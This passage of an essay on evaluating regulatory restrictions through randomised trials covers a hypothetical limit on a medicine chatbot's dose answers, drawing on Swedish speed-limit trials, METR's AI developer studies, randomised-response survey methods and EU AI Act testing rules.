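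The days with and without limits differed in other ways. The Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who studied similar limits in Denmark, noted wide differences in traffic conditions between the Swedish periods (Rasch (1969), in *Models for Description of the Time-Space Distribution of Traffic Accidents*). The Swedish committee tried to correct for this by estimating how far people drove each day. Erlander and colleagues describe its model, in which the expected number of accidents rises in a straight line with that day's traffic. This correction does not account for ice or for who was driving.

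The trial also tested the limit and its enforcement together. Police enforcing the limit might have recorded minor accidents that nobody would otherwise have reported, in which case the true reduction was larger than 18%.

Later Swedish evidence points in the same direction. Nilsson (1977), in *Trials with differentiated speed limits during the years 1968-1972*, reported that each reduction in the limit was accompanied by fewer accidents and injuries. *The Effect of the 70 km/h Speed Limit on Road Accidents* found fewer accidents on roads where Sweden cut the limit from 90 to 70 km/h, and also examined roads that stayed at 90. None of these trials is conclusive alone. Hauer (1983) argued that this is normal in road safety, where knowledge builds up from "small, noisy and diverse experiments", and that researchers who rely on significance tests will fail to learn from them. He recommended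 estimating the size of each effect and combining the evidence.

### When the restriction's effects outlast it

An on-and-off trial relies on people going back to normal when the rule is off. Suppose drivers slow down by 10 kilometres an hour under a limit and, out of habit, still drive 4 slower than usual on the days after it ends. The trial would then measure a difference of only 6. The problem would be worse in the chatbot trial, because users remember the answers they got when the feature was on.

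In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) studied this problem for software that advises people such as doctors. They reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they use the software repeatedly. In their proposed design, some participants have the software throughout, some never have it, some gain it at staggered dates and some lose it at staggered dates.

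Running this design with new users of the medicine chatbot could separate several effects that an ordinary trial mixes together. Comparing people who have just lost the dose answers with people who never had them would show the lasting effects of earlier use. Comparing people who have had the answers for weeks with people who have just received them would show how the answers' effect changes with practice. A regulator could then estimate how a permanent rule would affect existing users and people who join later.

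Wang and Baiocchi also show that randomizing every decision separately can bias the results. If the chatbot trial tossed a coin for each question, a user refused on Monday would soon learn to ask again on Tuesday, and the trial would measure the effect of these repeated attempts instead of the effect of the limit. But their own design makes each estimate less precise, because it divides people among many groups.

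### A fixed product and an independent evaluator

The company should keep the same version of the chatbot for both groups until the trial ends. This matters as much for the comparison group as for the restricted one. In the Facebook trial, Meta changed the comparison group's ranked feed halfway through. If the company has to fix a security flaw, it can make the same change for everyone and record the date.

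An old version becomes less relevant over time, and a company will not keep one for years. Both are reasons to run a short trial with many users instead of a long one with fewer.

Neither side should assign the groups or count the overdoses. The company could give an independent evaluator a final list of eligible accounts, and the evaluator would assign them to groups by lot. The evaluator should also use test accounts to check that each group gets the version it was assigned, since a software error could easily let some restricted users still get dose answers. Doctors who don't know which group a patient belongs to would decide which hospital admissions count as overdoses.

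If both sides deposit the evaluator's pay before the trial, neither can threaten to withhold it. The evaluator also needs a right to publish, which CAISI apparently lacked when it examined Fable 5's safeguards.

Two analysts should write the code separately and compare their results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a finding that about a quarter of articles contain serious coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share their data and code.

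### Measuring what people hide

The evaluator still has to find out what restricted users do instead. Device logs, like those planned in Bradford, cover only the devices people agree to have monitored. The evaluator could ask a random subset of households to log every phone and computer for a week, then use the result to correct the logs from everyone else. People who know about the logging may borrow a friend's phone, so even the corrected logs will miss some use.

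Testers can estimate how much the monitoring misses in each group by using **planted test cases**, like the imitation campaigns that a partner could have staged for OpenAI. Suppose the company's software is meant to flag conversations in which someone describes having taken an overdose. Testers hold 100 scripted conversations of this kind from accounts in each group, without telling the monitoring staff when. The software flags 40 in the comparison group and 20 in the restricted group, where the chatbot refuses early and the conversations are shorter.

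If the software flags 60 real conversations in the comparison group and 30 in the restricted group, the limit seems to have halved them. Dividing by the detection rates of 40% and 20% gives 150 conversations in each group, so the apparent benefit disappears. But this correction is imprecise, and with these numbers the 95% interval for the true change runs from about 47% fewer conversations to 89% more. Planted conversations also don't measure how many users took their questions to another company's chatbot.

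**Randomised response**, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, lets people answer an embarrassing question without revealing their own behaviour. Each user privately spins a spinner that has a 70% chance of landing on "I got dose answers from another chatbot this month" and a 30% chance of landing on "I did not". The user then tells the interviewer only whether the statement is true, not which statement it was.

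Let π be the true share of users who got answers elsewhere, p the chance of the direct statement, and λ the share who say yes. Then:

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π), so π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 38% say yes, then π, the share of users who used another chatbot, is (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40, or 20%. A yes reveals little about the person who gave it. Of every 100 users, 14 say yes because they had used another chatbot and drew the direct statement, and 24 say yes because they had not and drew the opposite statement. So someone who says yes has a 37% chance of having used another chatbot, compared with 20% for users in general.

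The cost of this privacy is precision. The variance of the estimate from n people is:

λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

With 1,000 people, the 95% interval is about 7.5 percentage points either side of 20%. If people answered a direct question honestly, it would be 2.5 points either side, so randomised response needs about nine times as many people for the same precision. With the spinner set to 90%, it would need only about twice as many, but someone who said yes would then have a 69% chance of having broken the rule, and might not trust the method.

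Some people will say no whatever the spinner shows. If a tenth of users do this, the share of yes answers falls from 38% to 34.2%, and the estimate falls from 20% to 10.5%. If this happens only in the restricted group, where using another chatbot breaks the rules, the survey would show a large drop in use that didn't happen. The evaluator should therefore use the survey together with logs and hospital records, and doubt any benefit that appears only in the survey.

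### Stopping, publishing and expiry

An analyst who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant difference will often find one by luck. Five equally spaced checks, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, have a combined risk of about 14%. The two sides can avoid this by planning one early check with a much stricter standard, such as a 0.1% risk of a false alarm. If they check after 36 overdoses, they would stop the trial only if the overdoses were split at least 29 to 7 between the groups. The rule should apply in both directions, because the limit could increase overdoses by sending people to a worse chatbot.

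It also makes sense to end the trial after a set number of overdoses instead of a set number of weeks. The regulator's prediction implies 72 overdoses across the two groups. If only 40 have occurred after eight weeks, the trial could continue, up to a final date that both sides agreed on at the start.

The evaluator should then publish the results before anybody announces a decision. In Britain, ministers announced the social media ban 29 days before the household pilot's report came out. The regulator could commit to a gap of at least 30 days between the results and the decision, and both sides could receive the results on the same morning. The evaluator should also publish the data, with personal details removed, so that critics can check the analysis.

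The rule for what happens to the restriction when the trial ends affects how people behave during it. If the restriction stays until someone proves it useless, the regulator gains from an inconclusive result. If it lapses until someone proves it useful, the company gains from one, and the company controls much of the data. One solution is for the restriction to lapse if the company has supplied everything it promised, and continue otherwise. The company then has a reason to cooperate, and the regulator has a reason to make the trial large enough to give a conclusive result.

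The two sides also need to agree on what counts as an inconclusive result and what happens after one. They might allow a single extension before the default applies. Without such a rule, a temporary restriction can continue for years because nobody wants to be responsible for ending it.

### Consent, and the people who refuse

Participants should normally be free to refuse, but the people who refuse may be the ones the restriction would affect most. METR ran into this problem when it tested whether AI speeds up experienced software developers. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, so half of the experiment was in effect a trial of banning it.

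METR's first trial ran from February to June 2025 and covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI made tasks 18% quicker for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% quicker to 9% slower. AI made tasks 4% quicker for the 47 new developers, with an interval from 15% quicker to 9% slower.

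METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and many who did take part held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

The bias could be large. Suppose a developer has 70 tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and 9.5 hours with it, and 30 that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 hours with it. If the developer submits only the 70, the trial will show a 5% time saving. Over all 100 tasks, AI reduces the total from 1,300 hours to 725, a saving of 44%.

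The real bias was probably smaller. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have been missing, and METR's first trial had already shown that developers can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Still, METR thinks AI likely saved more time than it estimated, which seems right.

Problems also arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

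METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Assigning each developer to work always or never with AI would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

In the medicine chatbot trial, refusals to take part could cause the evaluator to miss both harms and benefits of the limit. People who rely on the dose answers to manage an illness would refuse, and so would people who plan to misuse them. The evaluator can at least count the refusals and calculate how much they could change the result. Suppose a fifth of users refuse, and the limit prevents 30% of overdoses among the rest. If those who refuse overdose as often as everybody else, the limit would prevent 24% of all overdoses if it prevented none of theirs, and 44% if it prevented all of theirs.

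The company might argue that it can switch off an answer for a random group of users without asking them, because companies change their products every week without asking anybody. That would solve the problem of people refusing to take part. But users who haven't consented should not have their hospital records linked to their chats, so the company could test the limit this way only with outcomes that don't identify anyone. Trials can also put people at risk who never had a chance to refuse, like pedestrians in a city that is testing robotaxis.

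Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, before they go on the market. The developer must submit a plan to the national authority and get its approval, though in many cases 30 days of silence counts as approval. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more after notifying the authority and explaining why. Participants must give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask for their personal data to be deleted. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions about them.

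These testing rules have applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The testing rules would not normally cover the medicine chatbot trial, which removes a feature from a product already in use.

If the two sides borrowed these rules anyway, a twelve-month trial would still miss harms that take years to appear. The evaluator would also have to report how many people withdrew from each group, because a restricted group that loses its heaviest users will look safer than it is.

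### Acting before proof, or waiting for it

The regulator may reasonably refuse to wait for a trial. If the company has 10 million users and the regulator is right, leaving the dose answers on for eight weeks would cause 500 overdoses. Some harms are also too rare for any practical trial to detect, so requiring proof first would in effect permit them indefinitely. Hauer's point about road safety applies here too, because very few speed limits would exist if each one required a conclusive experiment.

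The company can reply that limits also do harm. Someone who cannot look up a safe dose may guess. A temporary limit can be politically hard to remove, and once it applies to everyone, there is no comparison group to show that it was a mistake. The company can also point out that regulators rarely hear from people who lost something useful.

Often the regulator could instead impose the limit on almost everyone at once and leave the dose answers on for a random 330,000 users, about 3% of the total. This trial would have about the same power to detect a halving of overdoses as one with two groups of 480,000. If the regulator is right, about 17 people in the unrestricted group would suffer overdoses that the limit would have prevented, instead of 500. Where the case for the limit is weak, the company could restrict only a small random group.

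Some people will object to leaving one group without the limit's protection. The objection is strong if there is already good evidence that the limit works. If nobody knows whether the limit helps or harms, it is not clear which group is worse off.

Before paying for a trial, the decision-maker should ask which results would change the decision. Suppose a minister has to choose whether to make the limit permanent. On the earlier figures, a limit that halves overdoses prevents £1 of harm per user and costs 20p, a net gain of 80p. A limit that has no effect loses 20p. If these are the only two possibilities, the minister should make the limit permanent whenever the chance that it works is above 20%.

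Now suppose the minister looks only at whether the trial finds a significant reduction. The full-sized trial has an 80% chance of finding one if the limit works and a 2.5% chance if it does nothing. A trial a tenth of the size has about a 14% chance of finding one if the limit works. The minister's belief that the limit works should then change as follows:

| Belief before the trial | Size of trial | Belief after a significant reduction | Belief after no significant reduction | Could the decision change? |
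|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Full | 93% | 8% | Yes |
| 95% | Full | Over 99% | 80% | No |
| 30% | One tenth | 71% | 27% | No |

In the first row, without a trial, the minister would impose the limit, for an expected gain of 10p per user. With a trial, the minister would impose it only if the trial showed a significant reduction, and the expected gain would rise to about 19p. The trial is therefore worth about 9p per user, or £900,000 across 10 million users, for every eight weeks the decision stands, before subtracting the cost of the trial.

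In the other two rows, the minister imposes the limit whatever the trial finds, so the trial does not affect this decision. A minister who is 95% sure would need a larger trial, or several, to change that decision. For a minister who starts at 30%, a disappointing result from the small trial is too weak to matter much.

A trial that cannot change the minister's mind might still persuade a parliament that starts with different beliefs, or show which workarounds to expect. If that is its purpose, the minister should say so at the start, because people who agree to give up something useful for eight weeks will usually assume the result could affect the decision.
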